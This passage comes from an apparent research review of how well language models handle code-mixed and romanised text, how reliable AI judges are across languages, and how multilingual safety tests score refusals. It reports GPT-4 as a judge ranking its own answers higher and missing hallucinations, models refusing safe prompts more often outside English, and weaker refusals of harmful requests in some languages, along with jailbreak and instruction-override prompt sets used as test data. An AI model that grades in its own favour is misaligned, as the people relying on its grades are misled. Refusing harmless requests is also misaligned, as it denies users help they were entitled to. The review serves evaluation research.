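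For each variant, GPT-5.2 rewrote every question in four ways. Besides the random and the natural-sounding switches, two prompts specified which language should supply the grammatical frame. With an English frame, a question about the school desks might be *What will the total kharcha for 250 desks be?* With a Hindi frame, it might be *250 desks ka total cost kitna hoga?*

Eleven models answered the questions. The table shows F1 scores, which for this test combine the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share it answers correctly among those it attempts.

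| Model | English | Mixed, average | Loss | English frame | Other frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 36.8 | 8% | 37.3 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.3 | 22.2 | 21% | 24.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.7 | 20.8 | 12% | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.3 | 16.5 | 26% | 17.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5 | 17.2 | 12% | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0% | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| *Average of all 11* | *16.9* | *14.6* | *13.5%* | *14.9* | *14.4* |

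Winata and colleagues give the average loss as about 11% but don't define it. Averaging the 11 models' percentage losses gives 11.8%, which is probably close to what they calculated. The average score falls by only 2.3 points, from 16.9 to 14.6. That is a 13.5% loss, higher than 11.8% because models with high scores count for more in it. Qwen3 4B loses almost nothing, but it can answer so few of the questions in English that its small loss is weak evidence of how well it reads mixed text.

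### The less natural version scores higher

Native speakers rated 100 questions per language in all four versions, without knowing which method had produced each version. On a scale of 1 to 5, naturalness averaged 3.88 when the other language supplied the frame and 2.99, the lowest of the four methods, when English did. Yet models had their highest average score on the English-framed questions.

This threatens the validity of any test built the same way. Measuring how well a model answers Hindi speakers requires questions like the ones they write. English-framed questions are less like these, but a model that reads English well may score higher on them, so the test could overstate how well the model answers Hindi speakers.

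The evidence for this trade-off is uneven, though. The two frames differ by only half a point on average, and nearly all of that difference comes from the two GPT-OSS models. The other nine models average 13.6 with an English frame and 13.5 with the other frame, and Llama 3.3 does worse with the English frame. The ratings are also rough, because nine of the 12 languages had only one rater.

For some combinations of model and language, however, the choice of frame matters greatly. GPT-OSS 120B scores 28.3 in English, 28.5 on English-framed mixtures with Japanese and 17.9 on Japanese-framed ones. A researcher could therefore report either no loss from mixing in Japanese or a loss of more than a third, depending on which frame they used. But the Japanese-framed questions contain little English, so the loss on them may come more from the Japanese than from the mixing.

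### Four versions of the same question

The same doubt applies to every comparison between mixed text and English. The Hinglish desk question contains Hindi, combines it with English, and writes it in Latin letters, and any of these could lower a score. To separate them, one would need to give a model four versions of the question: English, Hindi, mixed, and mixed and romanised. In the mixed version, the Hindi words are in Devanagari: *School ने 250 desks order किए, 600 rupees per desk. Total खर्चा कितना होगा?*

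If *E*, *H*, *M* and *R* are the scores on these versions, the total loss is

*E − R = (E − H) + (H − M) + (M − R)*

The first difference is the loss from moving from English to Hindi, the second is the loss from mixing English into the Hindi, and the third is the loss from romanisation. A negative difference is a gain. If the mixed version scores below both the English and Hindi versions, the presence of Hindi alone cannot explain the loss.

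CodeMixQA has English and code-mixed versions, and a romanised version for four languages, but no version entirely in the other language. GPT-4.1's loss of 3.3 points could therefore come from its weaker Hindi, Japanese or Marathi rather than from the mixing, and the English words might even reduce the loss.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* compares Hinglish with plain Hindi as well as English. Llama 3.1's answers were faithful, meaning free of hallucination, 86.4% of the time in English, 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in Hinglish. Qwen2.5 fell from 81.5% in English to 3.3% in Hindi and 5.9% in Hinglish. Both models therefore lost about as much in plain Hindi as in Hinglish. Llama's result is more informative because Qwen's Hindi score was so low that mixing could hardly have reduced it further. Even for Llama, the English words in Hinglish could have helped enough to hide any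 harm from switching between languages.

### When English words help

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used code-mixed versions of three standard tests: Belebele for reading, MMLU for knowledge and XNLI for inference. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced nouns in the English versions with Arabic, Chinese, French or German ones, and nouns in those languages with English ones. The table shows accuracy across the three tests, in per cent.

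| Model and other language | English | English with foreign nouns | Other language with English nouns | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 57 | 47 | 48 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arabic | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Arabic | 69 | 65 | 66 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, German | 69 | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, French | 69 | 65 | 68 | 68 |

On the mixed Arabic-English versions, models score between their English and Arabic results. Mistral scores about 10 points lower than in English but about 13 points higher than in Arabic. Whether mixing hurts Mistral therefore depends on the baseline, and Arabic is the relevant one for an Arabic speaker deciding whether to use some English words.

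The French and German results are better evidence that mixing itself lowers scores. Qwen2.5 72B scores 68% in French alone and 69% in English alone, but 65% when French nouns appear in English sentences. Weak French can't explain this drop, but bad substitutions might, since a French noun in the wrong sense can change a question or make it unanswerable. Mohamed and colleagues chose their method for generating the mixed text by having GPT-4o compare samples, which gives less assurance than a check by bilingual readers.

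Other studies use code-mixing to improve performance, mostly in languages that models handle poorly. Mazumder and Anil cite gains of up to 14.7 percentage points from putting mixed text in prompts. In *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR*, Llama 3.1 8B answered 51.8% of Assamese questions correctly. Prompting strategies that used code-mixing added 17 to 20 points, and the matching strategies that used English added 18 to 25. This suggests that code-mixing helps because it supplies some English.

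### Programming from Hinglish instructions

Losses can be much larger when a model has to follow detailed instructions. For their programming version of CodeMixBench, Sheokand and Sawant took 1,140 tasks that require a working Python function. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to translate the instructions into Hindi, then put some words back into English and romanised the rest. A model solves a task if its first program passes all the tests.

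The 17 models, all open-weight and with at most 15 billion parameters, solved an average of 35.2% of the tasks in English and 28.8% and 25.8% in the two Hinglish versions. StarCoder2-7B fell from 27.7% in English to 6.8% in one of the Hinglish versions, a relative loss of 75%. OpenCoder-8B scored slightly higher in that same version (51.3%) than in English (50.9%).

Sheokand and Sawant describe the version with the lower average as more heavily mixed. Their "mixing degree" is the share of switchable words that appear in English, which is 90% in this version and 60% in the other. If Hindi were the main difficulty, the version with more English should have been easier.

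The results for individual models are also odd. Eleven models score within about two points on the two versions. The other six lose at most about 4% of their English score when 60% of the switchable words are English, but 20 to 32% when 90% are. It is hard to see why a little more English would hurt only these six. They may have received the wrong prompts at one setting, though the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

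The study has no plain Hindi version, so it can't separate the effects of Hindi, mixing and romanisation. To check the meaning, the researchers translated the Hinglish back into English and used a program to compare it with the original. The average similarity was 90 out of 100. Individual tasks could still have a missing "not" or a wrong number, and either could make otherwise good code fail.

### Do larger models handle mixing better?

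In *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed languages between the parts of a test question instead of within its sentences. They started with English questions and randomly replaced the instructions, the question itself or the answer options with versions in other languages. In one example, an English question about safety equipment has two answer options in Chinese and two in Tagalog.

Small models often scored higher on these code-mixed questions than they averaged on single-language tests. As models grew, this advantage disappeared and scores tended to fall below the single-language average. Han and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't necessarily better at handling mixed languages.

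Part of this pattern could arise even if large models were better at switching between languages. The mixed questions still contain a lot of English, whereas the average they are compared with covers up to 61 languages, many of them low-resource. The English helps a small model that reads little else, but it helps a large model less because that model already reads the other languages fairly well. This explains why the advantage shrinks, but not why large models fall below their own average. That shortfall suggests that combining languages does hurt their performance, at least on questions that few people would write.

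### What changes in Latin letters

Most Hinglish is romanised. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of Hindi-English social media, in which 93.17% of Hindi speakers' posts were in Latin letters and 2.93% in Devanagari. These figures are old, and they may not apply to Hindi speakers' writing in general because the study examined mixed-language content.

Two studies compare the same text in native and Roman script, though neither set out to measure mixing. *Script Gap* (2025) tested five models on health messages from HealthBench, and they scored 5.4 points lower on average when the messages were romanised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 3 points. On messages from real users, some models lost 20 to 30 points in Kannada and Telugu, but those romanised messages also differed from the native-script ones in content and typing errors.

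*VakyArth* (2026) tests whether models understand implied meaning in four Indian languages. Average accuracy was 76.5% in the native scripts and 70.6% in Latin letters. In Malayalam, Qwen3-32B scored 23 points higher in the native script, while Command A scored slightly higher in Latin letters. The effect of romanisation therefore varies between models, even within one language.

CodeMixQA shows the same variation. Winata and colleagues found no clear pattern across its four Indian languages, but this is partly because romanising the text lowers some models' scores and raises others'. GPT-4.1's scores change by less than a point in all four languages. GPT-OSS 20B falls from 17.7 to 11.8 in Bengali and from 19.2 to 11.7 in Marathi, whereas Gemma 3 12B improves in both.

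Romanised text can make a mainly English model look multilingual. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing requests, a model with an English base scored 61.2% on native-script text but 84.6% on romanised and code-mixed text. A multilingual model scored 77.3% and 79.5% on the same two sets. The sets contain different questions, so these differences don't measure the effect of script alone. They do support the paper's warning that a high code-mixed score isn't evidence of multilingual competence.

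Nearly all the models named in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small, so the leading models of 2026 may not show the same losses.

### Possible causes

A tokenizer may keep a common English word whole but split a romanised word such as *kharcha* into several pieces. Sheokand and Sawant suggest that this makes romanised instructions harder to follow, but they didn't test it. Words in native scripts can also split into many pieces, so splitting wouldn't always put romanised text at a disadvantage. Mohamed and colleagues didn't find that mixing Arabic and Chinese into English consistently hurt performance more than mixing in French and German. A direct test would compare words of similar meaning and frequency that the same tokenizer splits into different numbers of pieces.

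Irregular spelling, such as *ni* for *nahi*, can't fully explain the losses on romanised text, because *Script Gap* still found a loss when the messages were identical apart from script. Researchers could measure the effect of spelling by giving a model the same sentence in several common spellings. Mazumder and Anil describe a related remedy, converting romanised text back to its native script. In sentiment analysis of romanised Arabic, automatic conversion led to an F1 score of 76%, close to the 78% from conversion by hand.

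Some apparent losses come from faulty questions that have lost some of their meaning. In CodeMixQA, the Toba Batak questions were rated below 3 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and GPT-4.1 had its lowest score on them, 33.6. But the Chinese and Korean questions averaged above 4.9, and GPT-4.1 still scored only about 36 on them, compared with 40.1 in English. Faulty questions therefore probably explain some of the loss in Toba Batak but little of the loss in Chinese and Korean.

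A model can also misread a sound question. Winata and colleagues used GPT-OSS 120B to classify the errors in Qwen3 30B's written reasoning, and it flagged more unsupported claims and unjustified conclusions when the questions were code-mixed. These labels describe the errors but don't show what caused them.

**Answers in the wrong language.** A model might understand a Hinglish question but reply in a language that the user or the scoring program doesn't accept. This can't explain much of the loss on multiple-choice tests, where the model only chooses an option, or on programming tests, where it replies in Python. It could matter in CodeMixQA, where models write free-form answers. All the reasoning models there wrote their reasoning in English even when the question was mostly in another language, but that doesn't mean their final answers were in the wrong language.

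Sheth and colleagues regard the shortage of code-mixed training text as a main reason for poor results. Mohamed and colleagues provide some support for this. Llama 3.1 8B had lost up to 11 points of accuracy on English text with foreign nouns, and its accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points after they trained it on about 14,600 examples of producing mixed text. They did not train a comparison model on the same sentences without mixing, so some of the gain may have come from extra training in the languages themselves.

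The prompt can matter more than any of these. When Mohamed and colleagues told models that the text mixed English with another language, Qwen2.5 72B rose from 65% to 72% on English with Chinese nouns, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 67% to 50%. Llama lost 17 points after a warning that should have made the task easier, several times what it had lost from the mixing.

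## Can AI models grade answers in these languages?

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by checking the letter, and an arithmetic answer by checking the number if it can read the number's format. But many questions people ask chatbots have no single answer to check against. If someone asks in Hindi how to take a medicine, many differently worded replies would be correct, and a grader has to understand a reply to tell whether it is correct.

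### Counting shared words

The older automatic methods compare a reply with a reference answer that a person has written. Suppose the reference is *Dawa khane ke baad lijiye* ("Take the medicine after eating") and two chatbots reply:

- *Dawai khaane ke baad lein* ("Take the medicine after eating")
- *Dawa khane se pehle lijiye* ("Take the medicine before eating")

The reply with *dawai* is correct. *Dawa* and *dawai* both mean medicine, *khane* and *khaane* are two spellings of the same word, and *lijiye* and *lein* are both polite ways to say "take". Exact match rejects both replies. Word error rate, a measure from speech recognition, counts the words one would have to substitute (*S*), delete (*D*) or insert (*I*) to turn the reply into the reference, and divides the total by the number of words in the reference (*N*):

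*WER = (S + D + I) / N*

The correct reply differs from the reference in three of five words, an error rate of 60%. The wrong reply differs in two, or 40%, so it gets the better score despite giving bad advice. BLEU also scores the wrong reply higher, because it shares more words with the reference.

Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that researchers developed these measures largely for English, which has fairly settled spelling and few word endings. Some newer measures, such as chrF, compare short sequences of letters instead of whole words. They would score *khaane* as a close match for *khane*, but they still can't detect that "before" reverses the advice.

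### How a judge's mistakes create or hide a gap

An LLM judge can in principle recognise that *dawai* is fine and *pehle* is not. Its prompt usually gives it a role, a rubric (the grading rules) and a format for its verdict, followed by the question and the reply. Some prompts also include a reference answer. The judge may accept or reject the reply, grade it from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two replies.

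Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a judge makes accept-or-reject verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers are right in both English and Hindi. In English, the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, so it reports an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%. In Hindi, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it reports 66%. The chatbot seems seven points better in Hindi, although it is equally good in both languages.

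The same mistakes can hide a real gap. If only 48% of the Hindi answers were right, this judge would still report 59%, the same as in English.

When the error rates are known, one can undo their effect:

*true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

For Hindi this gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), which is 0.36 / 0.60, or 60%. The error rates have to come from human labels in each language, because a judge's accuracy in English is little guide to its accuracy in Hindi. The error rates may also differ between chatbots if the judge favours some of them.

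The correction also needs more labels than one might expect, and it is most useful when the judge is already fairly accurate. Suppose Hindi speakers label 100 answers and 60 are right. Even if the judge has graded thousands more, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of about 10 points, so the judge's grades don't improve the estimate. If the judge were as accurate in Hindi as in English, the same number of labels would give a margin of about 5 points.

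### Grading the same answer in 25 languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) examined whether AI judges reach the same verdict in different languages. It tested five judges on question answering, arithmetic, translation, summaries and dialogue, covering 25 languages in all, with 142 to 1,191 items per language depending on the task. The judges were given the reference answers to grade, so every verdict should have been "correct".

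They treated each language as a separate rater and used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between them (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). They report an average of about 0.3, but the plain average of their published values is lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement with the English verdicts tended to be higher for European languages such as Spanish and German than for languages with less data, such as Telugu.

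These figures make some judges look worse than they are. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is very high when nearly every verdict is "correct". GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers on one question-answering test and had a kappa of only 0.14. Working backwards from those two numbers, its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 had almost the same kappa on translation, 0.15, but it accepted only 54% of the answers, and its verdicts in two languages matched about 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) also reports kappa near zero despite substantial agreement when judges graded reference answers.

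The design also tests only whether judges accept correct answers, so a judge that accepted everything would get a perfect result. Fu and Liu's results therefore show that some judges reject correct answers inconsistently, but not how often they accept wrong ones, which is the error that inflated the score in the Hindi example.

### Comparing judges with Indian speakers

Two studies in India had people and AI judges grade the same real answers. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) covered ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language, five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture, and between 12 and 20 models per language answered them. GPT-4 and three people per item compared 21,690 pairs of answers and rated 2,880 single answers for language quality, task quality and hallucination (invented content). People made about 91,000 judgements in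 total.

The table shows the average kappa, first among the people and then between the people and GPT-4.

| Task | Questions | Among people | People and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Choosing between two answers | Local culture | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Rating one answer | Health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Rating one answer | Local culture | 0.47 | 0.24 |

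GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other when it chose between answers on health and finance. It agreed with them least when it rated single answers about local culture. Its ratings matched people's particularly poorly in Bengali and Odia. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because Watts and colleagues measured its agreement with the combined verdict of three people, which is less noisy than one person's.

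An AI grader can often disagree with people on individual answers and still rank models much as they do, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons. In Marathi, GPT-4 and people agreed very little on which of two answers was better, yet the model rankings based on their judgments had a Kendall's tau of 0.82.

Mistakes that favour one model do not cancel out. GPT-4's own answers ranked 1.4 places higher on average when GPT-4 was the judge. It also tended to give higher ratings than people, and often missed hallucinations. When people found invented content in both answers of a pair, GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. One bad answer can be better than another, but Watts and colleagues noticed that confident inventions easily misled GPT-4. A judge like this accepts too many wrong answers, as in the Hindi example.

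*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the health part of Samiksha, a community-built evaluation. Five civil-society organisations advised on what people ask about health and what makes a good reply. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, such as whether eating papaya leaves helps with dengue. Three models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

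GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M rated the same answers. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's. Both models gave nearly every answer top marks, and ratings that vary so little can't correlate strongly with anything. When choosing between two answers, people preferred Qwen3's, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's. A health organisation that relied on GPT-4o would therefore have picked a different chatbot from the one its users liked best.

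The low correlation doesn't prove that the people were right. They were not doctors, and they rated accuracy by whether the information seemed trustworthy and correct to them. Their ratings are also merged into one set, so we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed. GPT-4o may be more reliable than the raters on facts about dengue but less reliable on whether a Kannada speaker would find an answer clear.

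Simple labels are easier to apply than these ratings. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge and native speakers agreed closely on whether replies in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi were safe, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.84. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports similarly close agreement on refusals in Indian languages other than Telugu.

These agreement figures don't show how well a judge grades code-mixed or romanised replies. One way to check is to give the judge the same correct reply in Devanagari, in Latin letters and in several common spellings. If its verdict changes, at least one verdict is wrong. Replacing "after" with "before" in each version would then show whether the judge detects a real mistake. This test doesn't require people to grade hundreds of replies, although a Hindi speaker should check the versions.

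### How often researchers check their judges

Many researchers use AI judges without testing them in the language being graded. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers from a November 2025 snapshot of the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language technology research. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge's output with human or reference labels in at least one language. In two, they tested only the judge's consistency, and in eight, they did not test it at all.

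The figure of 23 includes papers that tested the judge in only one of the languages it grades. For example, researchers built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Of the eight papers with no test, three involved grading answers in low-resource languages, and one of these used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text.

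GPT models judged answers in 26 of the papers and were the only judges in ten. If these models share a weakness in Nepali or Yoruba, it will affect many results, and the studies will seem to confirm one another. None of the papers covered an Indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific Islands.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Rewriting a judge's prompt takes little work, but a change that improves one model's grading may make another's worse. Mehrabi and colleagues tested nine prompting strategies on four open-weight models acting as judges in 27 languages, 18 of them African languages with little data. They collected more than a million grades on a scale of 1 to 5. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in grades, and the choice of strategy only 1.2%. Differences in how the strategies affected each judge explained another 5.6%.

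Translating the grading instructions into the language of the answer raised the average grade Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points while Gemma's rose by 0.76, although both graded the same answers with the same translated prompts. Gemma's grades probably rose partly because they were unusually low with the basic English prompt. Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some languages, so translation errors may also have affected the results. Even so, changing the language of the grading prompt in a Yoruba test could make a model look far better or worse for the same answers.

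Translating answers into English, so that a judge can work in its strongest language, lowered agreement with human ratings in one study. Mehrabi and colleagues tested four AI judges on 12,565 machine translations involving African languages, which people had rated for quality. With their results averaged over the judges, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.27 when the judge first translated the text into English, 0.37 when it read the original text with English instructions, and 0.40 when the prompt also assigned it the role of an evaluator suited to the task and language.

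This was a hard test for the method because the human raters had scored translation quality, and a second translation changes the wording they scored. Translating into English might work better for checking whether health advice is correct, though a translation error can make correct advice look wrong. It would still be a poor way to judge clarity, since a fluent English version can hide clumsy Hindi.

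A local rubric is useful because it determines what people and AI judges are grading, but it can't make up for a judge's lack of knowledge of the language. The rubric in Samiksha drew on the advice of Indian health organisations, yet the judges' ratings barely correlated with people's. More detailed rules may not help. When Fu and Liu asked GPT-4o to explain its verdicts under simple rules, its consistency across languages on a question-answering test rose from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.32. When they gave it a specific rule for each grade, the kappa fell to 0.22.

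### Using several judges

Fu and Liu combined the verdicts of Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse by vote, which should cancel out some of the judges' individual mistakes. The vote was usually more consistent across languages than the least consistent of the three judges, but it was more consistent than the best judge for each setting in only two of ten settings (five tasks, each with two kinds of verdict).

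Voting cannot remove mistakes that the judges share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared mistakes by having five judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rate 1,182 answers from the Pariksha data. Three people had rated each answer.

Their correlations make it possible to estimate what more judges could achieve. Suppose each judge has a correlation of *r* with a person and *c* with every other judge. If the ratings also vary equally, the average of *k* judges has this correlation with the person:

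*r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)*

As *k* grows, this approaches *r*/√*c*. The same formula works for averaging over people. The last two columns of the table give these limits, and the others show the correlations Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

| Rating | Two people | Two judges | Judge and person | Many judges and person | Many people and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
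| Hallucination | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Language quality | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

On language quality, the judges agree with one another as much as people do, but they agree much less with people. The average of two people's ratings would have a correlation of 0.43 with a third person's, which is higher than the average of any number of these judges could reach. The same is true of hallucination, where two people would reach 0.44. On task quality, a large group of judges would do slightly better than two people, because task quality depends on requirements that a judge can check.

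Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that groups of judges converge on their own shared view rather than the human one. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The researchers also trained judges on people's ratings of the Samiksha answers, which made the judges use more of the rating scale but raised their average correlation with people only from 0.08 to 0.13.

Multilingual voting can make an AI judge less accurate. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), it raised a judge's accuracy by about one point on four tests but cut it from 58.6% to 49.0% on a fifth and from 67.0% to 50.4% on a sixth.

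### People disagree too

Checking a sample by hand is the most direct way to measure a judge's mistakes. In *IndicSafe* (2026), for example, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 outputs, 5% of the total. But human labels also contain mistakes, which affect the estimates of a judge's errors. Suppose a judge is perfect, 60% of the answers are right, and the human labels are wrong for a random 10% of answers. The judge would then appear to accept 14% of wrong answers.

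The human raters in Pariksha agreed only moderately with one another, with kappas of about 0.5. Some found the concept of hallucination difficult to understand, and they had to search online to check facts. Grammatical errors made many of the Odia and Tamil answers hard to read. Raters may also disagree because they speak different dialects or want different things from a reply, in which case a majority vote hides a real difference between users. *Challenges and Recommendations* advises researchers to record raters' language skills, their expertise and the population they represent. The 15 people who wrote the Samiksha questions were aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly, so older patients might have asked different questions.

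Human grading is also slow. Watts and colleagues estimate about five minutes per judgement, which would come to about 7,600 hours for all of Pariksha. Few languages have enough available speakers for a study of that size, but a check on an AI judge can be much smaller. At the same speed, two people could each label the same 100 answers in a little over eight hours, and their disagreements would show how reliable the labels are.

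## Do safety evaluations fail in the same ways?

A judge in a safety test often has to decide whether the model should have answered at all, while a judge of medical answers has to decide whether the answer is right. Safety benchmarks measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do, but they involve the same steps as an arithmetic benchmark. Someone writes a request, usually in English, someone else translates it, the model replies, and a person or a program labels the reply. An error at any step can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

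The usual scores are:

- the share of harmful requests that a model refuses
- the share of harmless requests that it refuses, known as over-refusal
- the share of its replies that are toxic, for example because they insult or threaten someone
- the accuracy of a filter, a separate program that blocks harmful messages on their way to or from the model

Refusal and over-refusal have to be read together, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score and is useless.

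Early work found that model safety differs between languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a safety benchmark in ten languages, and gave an example of a model replying safely in English but unsafely in Chinese. The hardest requests were those that aren't openly violent, where it takes common sense to see that someone could get hurt. An unsafe reply to such a request may mean only that the model didn't detect the danger.

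Models can refuse harmful requests less reliably when they are written in other languages or a mixture of languages, so good results in English are weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Safety research still concentrates on English, according to the review *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong and colleagues, 2025), cited in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026). The audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues found hardly any safety tests for the languages with the least data.

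### When the model doesn't understand the request

A model may produce nothing harmful because it refuses, or because it couldn't follow the request. Many scoring schemes count both as safe. Suppose researchers send a model the same 100 harmful requests in English and in a low-resource language, L:

| Reply | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 60 |
| Incoherent | 2 | 25 |
| Harmful | 8 | 15 |
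| *Harmful share of coherent replies* | *8%* | *20%* |

If the researchers report the share of replies that do no harm, the model scores 92% in English and 85% in L, a gap of seven points. If they report refusals, the gap is 30 points. To see what the model does when it can produce a coherent reply, they can leave out the incoherent ones. With *h* as the harmful share of all replies and *i* as the incoherent share, the harmful share of coherent replies is

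*h / (1 − i)*

which is 8/98 in English and 15/75 in L.

The developer might then improve only the model's command of L. If the 25 requests that used to get incoherent replies turn out like the other 75, the model will refuse 20 of them and give harmful replies to five. Harmful replies then rise from 15 to 20 in a hundred, even though the model refuses as readily as before. But the 25 may differ from the others, since a model probably has most trouble with long requests and rare words. Based on the counts alone, the number of harmful replies could be anywhere from 15 to 40.

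*The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that in low-resource languages, models give less relevant replies because they follow instructions less well. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects a safety test. In early 2025, government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages: Cantonese, English, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Persian (Farsi), Swahili and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's instructions.

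The Telugu annotator labelled many replies harmless because they were irrelevant to the request. Other replies were so hard to read that they could pass as safe, although the model hadn't refused. One prompt asked whether a named pupil at a Japanese school was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. A model turned the pupil's name and school into "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School" and then declined to give private information about individuals. The refusal was correct, but the model had misidentified the pupil. Even in French, a high-resource language, some replies met the criteria only because the model had misinterpreted its instructions.

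The Telugu analysis suggests that the most appropriate reply to most of the prompts would have been "I don't understand this language", but the models hardly ever replied that way. During the project, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for unclear cases. They recommend more specific labels for replies that are off-topic, unreadable, invented or in mixed languages.

### Does a harmful request stay harmful?

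Translation can also remove the harm from a request. One English prompt in the joint test asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". A model that helps someone copy handwriting has done nothing wrong, but a test that counts refusals marks it down for helping. If the test instead rates how harmful the reply is, the mistranslation makes the model look safer.

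A language model used to translate a safety test may refuse to translate a dangerous-looking request, or may tone it down without flagging the change. If researchers drop the refused items, the translated test is milder than the English one.

Al Sahili and colleagues translated seven English resources into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Hindi, Persian, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Turkish. Four are collections of safety prompts: StrongREJECT, JBB-Behaviors, WildJailbreak and XSTest. WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and MATH-500 and AIME 2024 contain mathematics problems. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for the translation and instructed it to make the prompts neither safer nor more harmful.

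In WildChat and WildJailbreak, 978 of 6,820 translations failed. Repeated attempts, at first with GPT-4o, fixed all but four, which the researchers recorded as missing. But across all seven resources, 1.2% of the items that passed the automatic checks were still in English, most of them short XSTest questions. The researchers excluded all the untranslated items from comparisons between languages.

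To check whether harmful intent had survived translation, they asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to label 1,213 safety prompts as harmful or benign in all 12 languages, one version at a time. The translation got the same label as the English original 92.6% of the time. Of the prompts Gemma labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% benign in translation. But when given the two versions side by side, it marked only 0.3% of the safety and conversation items as softened.

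The true figure is probably between the two. Gemma's labels matched the original dataset labels for only 88.7% of the English prompts, so many of the changed labels must be Gemma's own mistakes. Al Sahili and colleagues note that language models tend to be lenient when they compare translations, so the 0.3% looks too low. On the translated prompts, Gemma matched the dataset labels for 85.2% to 88.4%. The researchers treat this drop of at most 3.5 points as a rough sign of how much translation changed the labels.

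Bilingual people were still checking the translations at the time of publication. The check covers 15 items per language, ten of them safety prompts. Even if all ten are sound, up to about a quarter of that language's safety translations could be faulty (at 95% confidence). The check could expose a translator that routinely softens requests, but it would probably miss one that softens 5% of them.

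### One model refuses too little, another too much

Al Sahili and colleagues gave samples of the translated items to two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, some of which look dangerous. StrongREJECT contains only harmful requests. Gemma rated how harmful each reply to them was, and the scores are shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

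| Measure and model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Persian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Llama | 97.5% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 69.5% |
| Unsafe prompts refused, Qwen | 81.5% | 80.8% | 83.9% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Safe prompts refused, Qwen | 6.4% | 13.0% | 19.8% | 22.9% | 20.6% |
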